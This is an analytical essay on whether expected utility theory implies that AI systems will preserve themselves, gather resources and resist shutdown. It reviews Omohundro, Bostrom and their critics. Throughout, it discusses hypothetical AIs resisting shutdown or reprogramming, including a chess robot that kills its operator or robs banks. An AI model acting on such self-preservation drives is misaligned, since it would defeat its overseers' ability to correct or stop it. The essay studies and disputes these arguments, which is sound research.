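# Whether expected utility maximisers must protect themselves, gather resources and resist shutdown

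## Expected utility and what it is said to imply

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It assigns each possible outcome a utility, which represents how strongly the chooser prefers it, and a probability under each available option. An option's expected utility is found by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability under that option and adding up the products. An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility is an expected utility maximiser. Economists have built on the theory since the 1940s, and artificial intelligence researchers adopted it to describe what an ideally competent machine would do.

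Some people, mostly those who worry about advanced AI, also argue that an expected utility maximiser will try to stay in operation, use resources efficiently and acquire more of them, almost regardless of what it values. The best-known version of this claim comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot whose utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a number, rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no more games, so outcomes in which someone unplugs it score very low. Omohundro argues that the robot will therefore try to prevent them, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

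If the robot's utility function instead rewarded winning this afternoon's game and attached no value to anything after that, the robot would still maximise expected utility. But once it was certain it had won, it would have no reason to care whether anyone unplugged it. So expected utility maximisation alone cannot explain why the robot in Omohundro's example resists being unplugged. Its behaviour also depends on what it maximises, what it believes and what options it has. Working out how much each contributes requires some care about what expected utility theory assumes.

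### Lotteries and the four axioms

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory a new foundation by deriving utilities from preferences. These are preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70 per cent chance of playing on and a 30 per cent chance of being off. The outcomes can be anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, mentions a banana, a million dollars and death, and allows one lottery to be an outcome of another.

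Von Neumann and Morgenstern placed four conditions, or axioms, on such preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. It never simply lacks a view.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes a first lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person drives in circles, burning time and fuel, and never ends up better off.
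- Continuity: if one lottery ranks between a better one and a worse one, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as the one in the middle. This rules out outcomes so wonderful or so terrible that even the tiniest chance of them outweighs everything else.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves the preference between them as it was. The essay *Why you must maximize expected utility* illustrates this with a bet on a coin, where a correct call of heads pays $10,000, a correct call of tails pays $100 and a wrong call pays $1. Anyone who would call heads should still call heads on learning that the organiser may cancel the game, since the call makes no difference to what happens after a cancellation.

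The theorem is that if an agent's preferences obey all four axioms, then there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Conversely, the preferences of any agent that maximises expected utility obey the axioms.

When there are finitely many outcomes, the proof gives a procedure for assigning utilities. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets utility 1. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That probability is the outcome's utility. Independence then allows each outcome in a complicated lottery to be replaced by its equivalent gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best outcome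 and the worst. The agent chooses the lottery that gives the highest chance of the best outcome after this reduction.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Any other scale and starting point would work as long as better outcomes still get higher numbers, so mathematicians call the utility function unique up to positive affine transformation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to the theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), compares utility to temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit measure equally well.

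In an example from the entry on expected utility, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The walker would most like to be dry with free hands, then dry but carrying an umbrella, then wet. The chance of rain is 0.6.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

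The walker takes the umbrella. Doubling every utility and adding 3 changes the totals to 13 for taking it and 11 for leaving it, so the walker still takes it. But suppose the utilities are instead 8 for free and dry, 4 for encumbered and dry, and 2 for wet. The three outcomes are still in the same order, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker leaves it behind.

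The two sets of numbers describe two different people. In the first set, carrying the umbrella lies halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so the walker would swap it for any gamble between the two with more than a 50 per cent chance of the best. In the second set, it lies a third of the way up, so the walker would accept any chance better than one in three. Leaving the umbrella at home offers a 40 per cent chance, so the first walker carries it and the second leaves it at home. A utility function therefore records which gambles an agent would accept, as well as how the agent ranks guaranteed outcomes.

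The theorem guarantees that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, some utility function fits them. That function need not describe anything going on inside the agent, which can satisfy the axioms without calculating any expected utilities. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that a utility function represents really has that function, and about whether rationality requires the axioms. Even if the answer to both questions is yes, what a maximiser would do with its off switch remains open.

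### What the utility function is about

The axioms constrain how preferences fit together but not what they are about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a consequence, as the term is now used, includes any fact about the situation that matters to the person choosing. The preferences also don't have to be selfish. The encyclopedia gives the example of a parent who would rather die than let a child die, and nothing in the theory counts against that preference.

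The same goes for machines. Suppose a robot can make its shutdown slightly more or less likely, at a small loss of utility. If it assigns utility 1 to running and 0 to being off, and the loss is small enough, it will resist shutdown by making it less likely. If the two utilities are swapped, it will take the same loss to make shutdown more likely, so it seeks shutdown. If they are equal, it will accept shutdown, because it gains nothing by changing the probability. All three robots satisfy all four axioms, so the axioms don't determine whether a robot resists, seeks or accepts shutdown.

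Defenders of the claim about survival reply by distinguishing two kinds of goal. An agent values a final goal for its own sake, and pursues an instrumental goal only because it helps with something else. The chess robot's final goal is winning games, and if it guards its plug, it does so instrumentally. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that designers could build an agent that places no final value on its own survival, and it might still have instrumental reasons to survive. He makes this the first case of a general thesis. The fact that a utility function need not mention survival therefore doesn't answer Omohundro, because the chess robot's utility function never mentioned it.

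Instrumental goals, however, depend on more than the utility function. In decision theory, an agent's final values apply to outcomes, but its ranking of acts also depends on which acts are available and how likely each is to produce each outcome. If a chess robot believes that a stronger player will take over its matches as soon as it is switched off, it has a chess-related reason to let people switch it off. Two agents with identical utility functions can therefore treat the off switch completely differently if their beliefs or abilities differ.

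It also matters whether the outcomes are states or histories. A state is how the world is at one moment, while a history is a complete sequence of the agent's actions and observations. A utility function that counts the trophies on a robot's shelf at the end of the year is defined over states. It assigns the same utility whether the robot won the trophies or stole them, if the final state is the same in every respect. A utility function over histories can assign different utilities to these cases. For example, it can give low utility to every history in which the robot cheats or blocks a hand reaching for its off switch.

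If each history determines its final state, we can turn a utility function over states into one over histories by giving each history the utility of its final state. The reverse is impossible whenever the agent prefers one history to another that ends in the same state.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies both to preferences over future states and to preferences over whole histories of the universe. *Why you must maximize expected utility* explicitly allows for histories, because it defines an outcome as everything that matters to the agent in a full description of the world, past, present and future. Arguments about AI have often depended on which kind of preference the agent has. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* contrasts a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, on agents with preferences over future states, with a 2018 essay by Rohin Shah, on agents with preferences over histories.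 It is fairly easy to see why an agent with preferences over future states would want to be around to bring about the right one. Preferences over histories allow much more, since any behaviour at all maximises some utility function over histories.

### The claimed consequences

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) listed four "drives" that self-improving systems would show: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Self-preservation means acting to avoid destruction, damage and shutdown. Efficiency means getting more of whatever the agent values out of the energy, matter, time and computing power it already has, and resource acquisition means getting more of those resources. Creativity has played little part in the dispute over off switches.

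Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge of the kind people sometimes have to resist. Most people file their tax returns for good instrumental reasons, for example, but no one says they have a drive to do so. Bostrom instead calls the idea instrumental convergence. This is the thesis that certain instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

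The argument from the theorem to the drives is often very short. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* sets out the usual steps: agents that do not maximise expected utility are liable to follow strategies that are worse by their own standards than others they could have chosen; sufficiently advanced machines will not do that; so advanced machines will maximise expected utility. Writers then typically add that such machines are likely to acquire power and resources and to resist shutdown. This last claim needs its own argument, because the earlier steps concern only the consistency of the machine's choices.

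The word "economic" is ambiguous, which makes it easy to miss the gap between choosing consistently and acquiring resources. In a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro argued that self-improvement pushes a system towards behaving as "a rational economic agent", and he went on to describe machines that want space, time, matter and energy. In microeconomics, an economic agent is one that chooses consistently, whatever its preferences. In ordinary speech, economic behaviour means acquiring things, trading them and dividing them sensibly among uses. A hermit who consistently prefers to own less, and so gives everything away, is an economic agent in the first sense but hardly in the second. The representation theorem covers consistency, but whether an agent also acquires resources depends on what it prefers and on what resources can do for it.

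### Three readings of "implies"

People who say that expected utility maximisation implies self-preservation may mean any of three things, and evidence that would settle one can be irrelevant to another.

On the universal reading, every expected utility maximiser protects itself, whatever its utility function. This is a claim of logic, so a single counterexample refutes it, and Omohundro (2016) supplies one in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. He reduces the case for self-protection to a sentence about a chess player that plays no chess once someone turns it off, then concedes that the logic does not apply to "perverse" goals such as the goal of turning oneself off. His more sweeping sentences can sound universal, but their premises usually concern "most goals" or "almost all goals". It would be unfair to hold him to the universal reading, though readers who remember only those sentences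 may well believe it.

The statistical reading weakens "every" to "most", so the claim becomes that the great majority of utility functions favour staying in operation and gathering resources. Bostrom's "wide range" of final goals suggests this reading but gives no proportion. There are infinitely many utility functions, so "most" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to weigh them, which outcomes they range over and what the agent can do. These choices can change the result. Suppose an agent can reach three outcomes by staying on and one by shutting down, and each of the four is equally likely to be its favourite. Then it favours staying on with probability three quarters. But if the utility function distinguishes three ways of being off, according to who pressed the button, and each of the six outcomes is equally likely to be the favourite, the probability falls to one half,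 even though the machine and its options are the same.

On the practical reading, the claim is about the systems people will in fact build. Omohundro relies on this reading when he sets aside the exceptions because they "aren't relevant for most real systems". It predicts that real systems will come close to maximising expected utility, and that what they maximise will be something survival and resources help with. Mathematics alone can't establish either prediction. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* takes up the first and considers how a theorem could affect a machine. It argues that the pressure would have to come through particular channels. An agent may have reasons to repair its own inconsistent preferences, and designers or selection procedures that aim at success may favour consistent agents. Observation is needed to find out how strong these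 pressures are.

A machine whose only goal is to turn itself off disproves the universal reading. It barely affects the statistical reading, because its utility function is one among infinitely many, and it gives almost no evidence about the practical reading, because hardly anyone wants to buy such a machine. The statistical reading doesn't settle the practical one either. Designers and training procedures shape a machine's preferences rather than picking them at random, so they could produce a machine that leaves its off switch alone or one that resists shutdown, however rare that kind of utility function is.

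## The informal argument from having a goal to surviving and gathering resources

The chess robot that guards its plug usually appears on its own. In Omohundro's early work it comes near the end of a longer argument about machines that improve themselves. He gave that argument in a 2007 lecture, posted as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), and then in a conference paper, *The basic AI drives* (2008). By an intelligent system he means one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He doesn't care whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. In a short talk on the paper, Omohundro takes roughly these steps:

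1. A powerful enough system can change its own software and hardware. Finding a better algorithm takes effort once and pays off for as long as the system runs, so the system has a strong reason to improve itself.
2. A change that subtly altered its goal would make it behave badly, judged by its present goal, for the rest of its existence. It will therefore study itself before changing anything, and it will make its goals explicit so that later versions go on serving them.
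3. Goals conflict. A machine that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how much each matters, and a utility function records the answer. Inconsistent preferences waste resources, so the system will remove them and come to resemble an expected utility maximiser.
4. It will protect its utility function, because a later version that maximised something else would do worse by the present one.
5. It will protect itself, because a robot that is off or in pieces plays no chess.
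6. It will gather space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), because almost any goal goes better with more of them.

Someone can doubt the first three steps, in which a machine turns itself into an expected utility maximiser, and still accept that a machine maximising chess wins would resist being unplugged.

In his 2007 lecture, Omohundro overstates the step from having a goal to wanting to survive. He says that for most agents, an outcome in which the agent dies has the lowest possible utility. But in his own example, a robot's utility is the total number of games it wins. A robot that wins 900 games before someone unplugs it scores 900, while one that runs forever in a locked cupboard without playing scores 0. Being unplugged only stops the robot from adding to its total, so how much it values staying on should depend on how many more games it would win.

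In his 2013 essay, Omohundro imagines a chess-playing robot that expects its roboticist to keep trying to unplug it. The robot then has a reason to kill the roboticist, because nothing in a utility function about chess counts against murder. It also has a reason to rob banks, because it could spend the money on chess books and tutors. In the 2007 lecture, the robot "wants to build a spaceship", since most resources are in space and it may be planning a very long way ahead.

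### What can counteract a drive

Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for something to counteract it. In the 2007 lecture, he explains that an agent whose top-level goals contradict a drive doesn't have to follow it, but will be economically worse off if it doesn't. He also applies the argument to an agent only "if its goals are improved by having more resources", which is a more modest claim than the talk of spaceships suggests.

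Omohundro is pessimistic about some ways of counteracting the drives, though. If designers give a machine a revulsion to changing its own code, he expects it to try to get around the revulsion, perhaps by building a second machine to run the modified program. This works because the revulsion covers only one kind of act. If the utility function instead gave a low value to every history in which the machine brought about such a change by any route, building a second machine would gain it nothing. Designers would still have to specify "any route" correctly, which may be very hard, but that is a problem with writing the utility function, not with expected utility theory.

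Tim Tyler, an early critic, thought this sort of engineering quite feasible. He suggested assigning a high enough utility to being off, and judged that building a superintelligent machine that switches itself off at a set time was a reasonably tractable problem. Omohundro also recommends shaping the utility function, in his case by adding prosocial terms, so he and Tyler disagree mainly about how hard it is to get the terms right.

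In several of Omohundro's exceptions, a machine changes its own utility function. It might delete a part it never expected to use, to save storage space. In a conflict, it might adopt a desire for revenge even when revenge would leave it worse off, and show its opponents the new code so that they believe its threats. Omohundro later added cases of duress. A poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might avoid destruction by accepting new goals that keep some of its old ones. The chess robot would ordinarily resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, but it would agree if the only alternative were the scrapheap, because it could then still play some chess.

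The argument for survival also has exceptions. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the less capable one may decide to destroy itself so that the more capable one can take over. It also mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

### Bostrom's more careful version

Bostrom's 2012 paper argues from the agent's final goal rather than from self-improvement. If the goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios an agent that still exists can help achieve it. Bostrom concludes only that such an agent would care about its survival "to some degree", under "a fairly wide range of conditions". He does not say that death is the worst outcome, or that the reason to survive outweighs every other reason.

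Bostrom also doubts that survival matters much for software. A program that can copy itself or move between computers may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals carries on. He therefore treats keeping one's final goals as more fundamental than keeping one's body. Omohundro had made a similar point about copies, but thought each copy would usually still protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

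Bostrom makes a stronger claim about resources, arguing that even an agent with a limited goal may acquire them without limit. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it could use extra resources to check, and then to check again. Each check helps less than the last, but if the agent loses nothing by acquiring resources and has no better use for its time, it will keep acquiring them.

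Whether gathering resources is worthwhile depends largely on an agent's technology and its rivals. Bostrom thinks that self-replicating space probes could let a superintelligence without rivals gather resources with very little effort, because it would need to build only one successful probe, whose descendants would do the remaining work. He exempts agents that lack such technology, for which gathering resources may not be worth the effort. An agent with rivals may also start too late and find that others have already taken everything within reach.

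### Five premises behind the plug

Popular versions leave most of these conditions out. An article in Scientific American calls the wish for self-preservation "a logical consequence" of the fact that a dead machine can't achieve its purpose. A robot sent to fetch coffee, on this account, has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. To get from the coffee to the switch by logic alone, though, one needs at least five further premises:

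- **The goal concerns the future.** Something the agent values must still be undecided when the question of shutdown comes up.
- **The agent's continued operation helps.** The goal must go better, in expectation, if this agent keeps running than if it stops.
- **The agent models itself and the switch.** It must represent the fact that someone could turn it off, and what would follow.
- **Resisting is possible and cheap.** The agent must have some way to make shutdown less likely, at a cost smaller than the benefit.
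- **Nothing else it values outweighs the gain.** Its utility function must not attach a greater loss to resisting.

An expected utility maximiser that meets all five conditions will resist shutdown, because resisting then has the higher expected utility. Expected utility theory doesn't guarantee that any of the conditions hold. Whether the coffee robot meets them depends on details that the example omits. If a colleague will bring the coffee anyway, the robot's continued operation adds little. If disabling the switch takes ten minutes and the coffee gets cold, resisting has a significant drawback. Once the coffee has arrived, the goal no longer seems to concern the future, although a robot that is unsure whether it has succeeded, like the paperclip maker, might want to keep running so that it can check.

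Omohundro and Bostrom could reasonably answer that these premises hold for most ambitious goals pursued by capable machines. Long projects usually go better when someone who cares about them keeps working on them, and more capable agents will know more about their off switches and have more ways to prevent their use. This reply is a good reason to take the argument seriously, but it rests on an empirical judgement about goals and circumstances, which critics have challenged at several points.

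### Can a chess program care about its plug?

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that the chess example's premise about modelling the switch is wrong. Programmers define a chess program's goal relative to a search space of chess positions and moves, and winning has no meaning for the program outside that space. Greater computing power would let it examine more positions, but would never lead it to torture a grandmaster, because that isn't a move in chess.

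The paper argues that the obvious reply, giving the program a wider search space, begs the question. If someone teaches chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill people, nobody should be surprised when it kills its opponent. On this view, the danger comes from the actions people made available to the drone.

This is right about ordinary chess programs, and it counts against Omohundro's claim that his conclusions cover every system discussed at the conference, once it is powerful enough. A program can get better at searching chess moves without ever considering other actions. But Omohundro also specifies a system that can model the future effects of its actions, and the post's author accepts that a system which considers actions outside chess could find the strategies he describes. So they disagree more about which machines resemble the robot than about the robot itself.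 The objection is much less reassuring for a program that writes and runs code on its own computer, because the actions it searches over include ones that affect that computer.

### Helping a goal and pursuing it

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad splits the convergence thesis into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad questions Bostrom's inference from the first to the second. Several later writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone but then rely on Goal Pursuit.

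Thorstad objects that agents have more than one goal. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that even if most agents pursue power, it takes a further argument to show that they would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies the same objection to self-preservation. The usual argument starts from the premise that survival helps an agent achieve some final goal. Predicting that the agent will try to survive requires the stronger premise that survival helps it achieve its final goals as a whole, after weighing them against each other. An agent that also cares about human preferences might achieve its goals less well overall if it fought off a person trying to shut it down.

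A good reply in defence of the original argument is that an expected utility maximiser has a single utility function, which covers everything it values. If resisting shutdown has higher expected utility than every alternative, the agent resists, because any scruples it has are already included in that function. The agent therefore pursues whatever helps its goal, provided that "goal" means the entire utility function and "helps" means "does better than anything else the agent could do". But under those definitions it is much harder to know that survival helps. Omohundro can predict the chess robot's behaviour so easily only because its utility function contains nothing except chess.

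Adding a penalty for disobedience doesn't always solve the problem, either. Suppose a robot gains 1 unit of utility for each game it wins and loses 50 if it defies its operator. It accepts shutdown if defiance would let it win another 40 games, but resists if defiance would let it win another 60. When a utility function simply adds up wins and the robot can look far enough ahead, the total can outgrow any fixed penalty. Thorstad calls a dramatic version of this "rapid swamping", and he sees no good argument that people will build agents with such lopsided values.

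Part of Thorstad's case is that modern systems understand moral considerations. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence against the idea that such a machine would take instructions absurdly literally. It is much weaker evidence about which considerations would determine the system's actions, since a system can describe a value correctly without giving it much weight.

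In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), Nathaniel Sharadin raises a difficulty about the word "help". Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument with two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. The second is that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have. It follows that almost any such agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

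Sharadin accepts the link between reasons and promotion, but argues that philosophers' accounts of promotion don't support the premise about resources. He considers probabilistic accounts, on which promoting a goal means making its achievement more likely, and accounts based on how an action fits with a goal. He thinks both kinds undermine the worrying conclusion, and his argument doesn't depend on a few bizarre goals.

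For expected utility maximisers, the best reply is to compare the expected utilities of actions, which doesn't require settling what "promotes" means. Omohundro says to predict such an agent by looking for the action that increases its expected utility the most. Defenders must then show that an action such as gathering resources increases expected utility more than the alternatives, not merely that it helps. Building a second data centre, for example, might slightly raise the chance that an agent counts the sand on a beach correctly, yet help less than starting to count. A claim about most goals would require making this comparison across a huge range of utility functions and situations. Alexander Turner later attempted this with theorems about simplified environments.

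### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Southan, Ward and Semler raise a different objection to Omohundro's step about protecting the utility function. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it, but an agent can give up a goal without ever doing that. Their example is Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night, so when she turns down a friend's cake on Tuesday, she isn't failing to pursue a goal she still has.

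Several people objected in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. One described Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic says that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and pressing the button is necessary to get one. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, reasons in the same way about a paperclip maximiser that considers devoting itself to ecosystems instead. Häggström says it should choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which is almost always to keep its current goal.

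Another commenter stated the disagreement formally. An agent might maximise the expected sum of V₀(sₜ), where V₀ is its current utility function and sₜ is the state of the world at a later time t. This agent judges the whole future by its present values, so it has a reason to protect its utility function. Or an agent might maximise the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ), where Vₜ is the utility function it has at time t. This agent judges each moment by the values it will have then, so it would like to replace its utility function at once with one that is very easy to satisfy.

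An expected utility maximiser in the usual sense is the first kind of agent, because the theory ranks options by the preferences the agent has when it chooses. The timing problem therefore barely weakens the claim that such an agent will normally protect its utility function. Southan largely concedes this in the discussion. He finds it plausible that AIs will have preferences of the first kind, and says he denies only that instrumental rationality by itself requires goal preservation. This corrects Bostrom's wording, but only on a narrow point. Southan's reasoning also seems to apply to survival, since a robot that lets someone unplug it will then have no goal to fail at.

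Even an agent that judges the future by its present values won't necessarily protect them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) describes agents that use their current reward function to evaluate the future but ignore how changing that function would affect their later behaviour. Under certain assumptions, including that rewards depend only on the state of the world, such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its future reward function. A chess robot built this way would plan as if it were going to keep playing chess, so it would have no reason to stop someone from reprogramming it to play checkers. The argument that an agent would resist reprogramming assumes that the agent takes into account how its behaviour would change afterwards.

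### What humans show about the drives

In *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh test Omohundro's thesis against existing intelligent agents, namely humans. They separate the weak claim that a generic AI design could end up with the drives he describes from the strong claim that it very probably would. They consider the weak claim nearly certain, but argue that the strong claim fits poorly with human behaviour. If AIs could have any motivation that a human can have, one would expect humans to show the same drives. Yet many people reject high-powered careers, some avoid learning for religious reasons, and some sacrifice their mental abilities for other pleasures.

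Commenters on the forum thought this misunderstood instrumental goals. Someone who trades mental sharpness for pleasure is giving up an instrumental good for something they value for itself. One commenter wrote that it would be silly to conclude from people's trips to Tahiti that they don't earn money in order to buy things they want. Another attributed some of the examples to human limits, such as short working lives, the effort of learning and a strong preference for rewards that come soon.

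The Tahiti reply is good, but it makes the drives less alarming. If an agent can value resources instrumentally and still spend them freely on other things, it can also value its own survival and give it up when something else matters more. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore say the strong claim also assumes that realistic AIs will have utility functions simple enough to generalise about, and will be willing to sacrifice anything else to their goals. They suggest treating Omohundro's robot as a simplified model, like economists' supply and demand curves, that can be useful even where it is wrong. Designers who think their own machine would behave differently could then explain which feature would cause the difference.

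## What representation theorems and money pumps say about behaviour

Omohundro expects machines that improve themselves to end up resembling expected utility maximisers. If all we know about a machine is that it maximises expected utility, we can't predict anything about its behaviour, including whether it will try to avoid being unplugged. This is because every possible way of behaving maximises some utility function if utility may depend on whole histories, as a short proof shows.

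### A utility function for any behaviour

A policy is a rule for what to do after each possible sequence of past actions and observations. For any policy, however bad, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history in which the agent always acts as the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history.

An agent that follows the policy always produces a history worth 1, however the world responds, so its expected utility is 1 whatever probabilities it assigns to those responses. No history is worth more, so no other policy can do better, and one with any chance of acting differently does worse. For a policy that chooses randomly, a history instead gets utility 1 if every action in it is one the policy might have chosen.

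Expected utility maximisation on its own excludes no behaviour. In a 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches. It gathers no resources, and it would be odd to call twitching its goal, but it maximises expected utility. So does a robot that stands still whatever happens, even when someone unplugs it, under a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which it stands still and 0 to any history in which it steps aside.

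The example depends on assigning utility to the whole history. Shah's version gives the robot one point for each correct action, and a commenter noticed that a robot maximising its total would resist shutdown if running longer allowed more correct actions. Suppose someone will unplug the robot after ten twitches. If it twitches until then, it scores 10. If it uses the fifth step to block the plug and then twitches another thousand times, it scores 1,004. This robot behaves just like the first twitching robot until someone reaches for the plug.

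Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a compact way to describe an agent's choices, but someone has to supply the utilities. Shah suggests imagining a universe without chance, where a machine predicts everything perfectly. The machine doesn't need probabilities, and the axioms require little more than transitivity. A dangerous machine would presumably still be dangerous there, but it is hard to see how anyone could infer from transitivity that a machine would take over the world.

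### When only goods count

The proof fails if we restrict what utility may depend on. Suppose utility depends only on how many apples and oranges the agent ends up with, and always rises when the agent has more of one fruit and no less of the other. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky 2017) describes a trader, Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then swaps one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange.

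Alice could have kept all 8 apples by refusing every trade. If she knew which trades were coming, no utility function of the permitted kind makes her choices optimal, because every such function ranks 8 apples and an orange above 5 apples and an orange. Yudkowsky claims more generally that either some set of exchange rates is consistent with all her trades, or she could have rearranged the trades to get more of some fruit without getting less of any other.

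Both parts of the restriction are necessary. If utility depends only on the final basket but is the same for every basket, Alice's trades are as good as any others, and if she prefers fewer apples, they may even serve her well. The description of the outcome must also leave out how she got there. If the final state of the world includes a record of her trades, a utility function over states can depend on that record, and we can again construct one to fit whatever she does.

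Restricting utility to states doesn't determine whether a robot will resist shutdown either, because the state with the highest utility may be one in which the robot is off.

### The money pump

Omohundro and Yudkowsky both predict that advanced machines will resemble expected utility maximisers, and both rely on money-pump arguments. As Johan Gustafsson defines them in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), these arguments aim to show that rationality requires some condition on preferences. They do so by describing a possible situation in which an otherwise rational agent that violates the condition ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

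Yudkowsky's example is a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza.

1. For one cent, the diner can have pineapple instead. The diner prefers pineapple, so pays.
2. The waiter offers to replace the pineapple with onion for nothing. The diner prefers onion and accepts.
3. The waiter offers to replace the onion with mushroom, again for nothing. The diner prefers mushroom and accepts.

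The diner now has the original slice and one cent less, and a hundred rounds would cost a dollar. Refusing all three offers would have been better by the diner's own standards, because the diner would have the same slice and more money. Decision theorists call a strategy dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

In his 2007 lecture, Omohundro says he prefers this approach to starting from axioms because it's hard to argue that a machine that has developed in some complicated way must obey a particular list of axioms. He thinks it is much more convincing to point out what the machine loses if it doesn't.

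Omohundro also expects machines to be more consistent than animals. He gives the example of a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's shiny car bumper for a rival, flew at it for hours, and came back every day for a month. Evolution would have removed this habit if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, but it only corrects mistakes that arise. A self-improving machine could search for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. He expects it to remove them if doing so doesn't take too many resources, and so to end up choosing consistently.

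Yudkowsky's claim is a bit more cautious. He accepts that perfect consistency is usually impossible to compute. But if a machine is much more intelligent than we are, he argues, we probably won't be able to find its remaining inconsistencies, so it may make sense to treat it as consistent.

Money pumps give little support to the prediction that agents will gather resources. Omohundro defines a vulnerability as something that burns up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. But an agent that doesn't care about money loses nothing it values when someone takes its money. His argument therefore assumes that the agent would rather keep its resources, so it can't be independent evidence that the agent will want them.

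Representation theorems and money pumps don't support the prediction that a machine will resist being unplugged. The robot that stands still prefers histories in which it stands still to histories in which it doesn't. This preference isn't cyclic, and no series of trades can leave the robot worse off by that standard without its consent. A machine that removed every vulnerability it could find would have no reason to remove this preference.

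### Round trips

Detecting circular preferences is also harder than it looks. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, considers someone who pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller cares about histories, the trip itself may be worth $150. If only states matter, and the traveller could have stayed put, the traveller seems to have wasted the money.

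But the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because by the end of the trip they are slightly older, have new memories and may be sunburnt. Most people would ignore such differences, but the axioms allow an agent to care about them a great deal. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, makes a similar point about someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The trader may prefer a banana to an apple at the first moment, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third, in which case their preferences contain no cycle.

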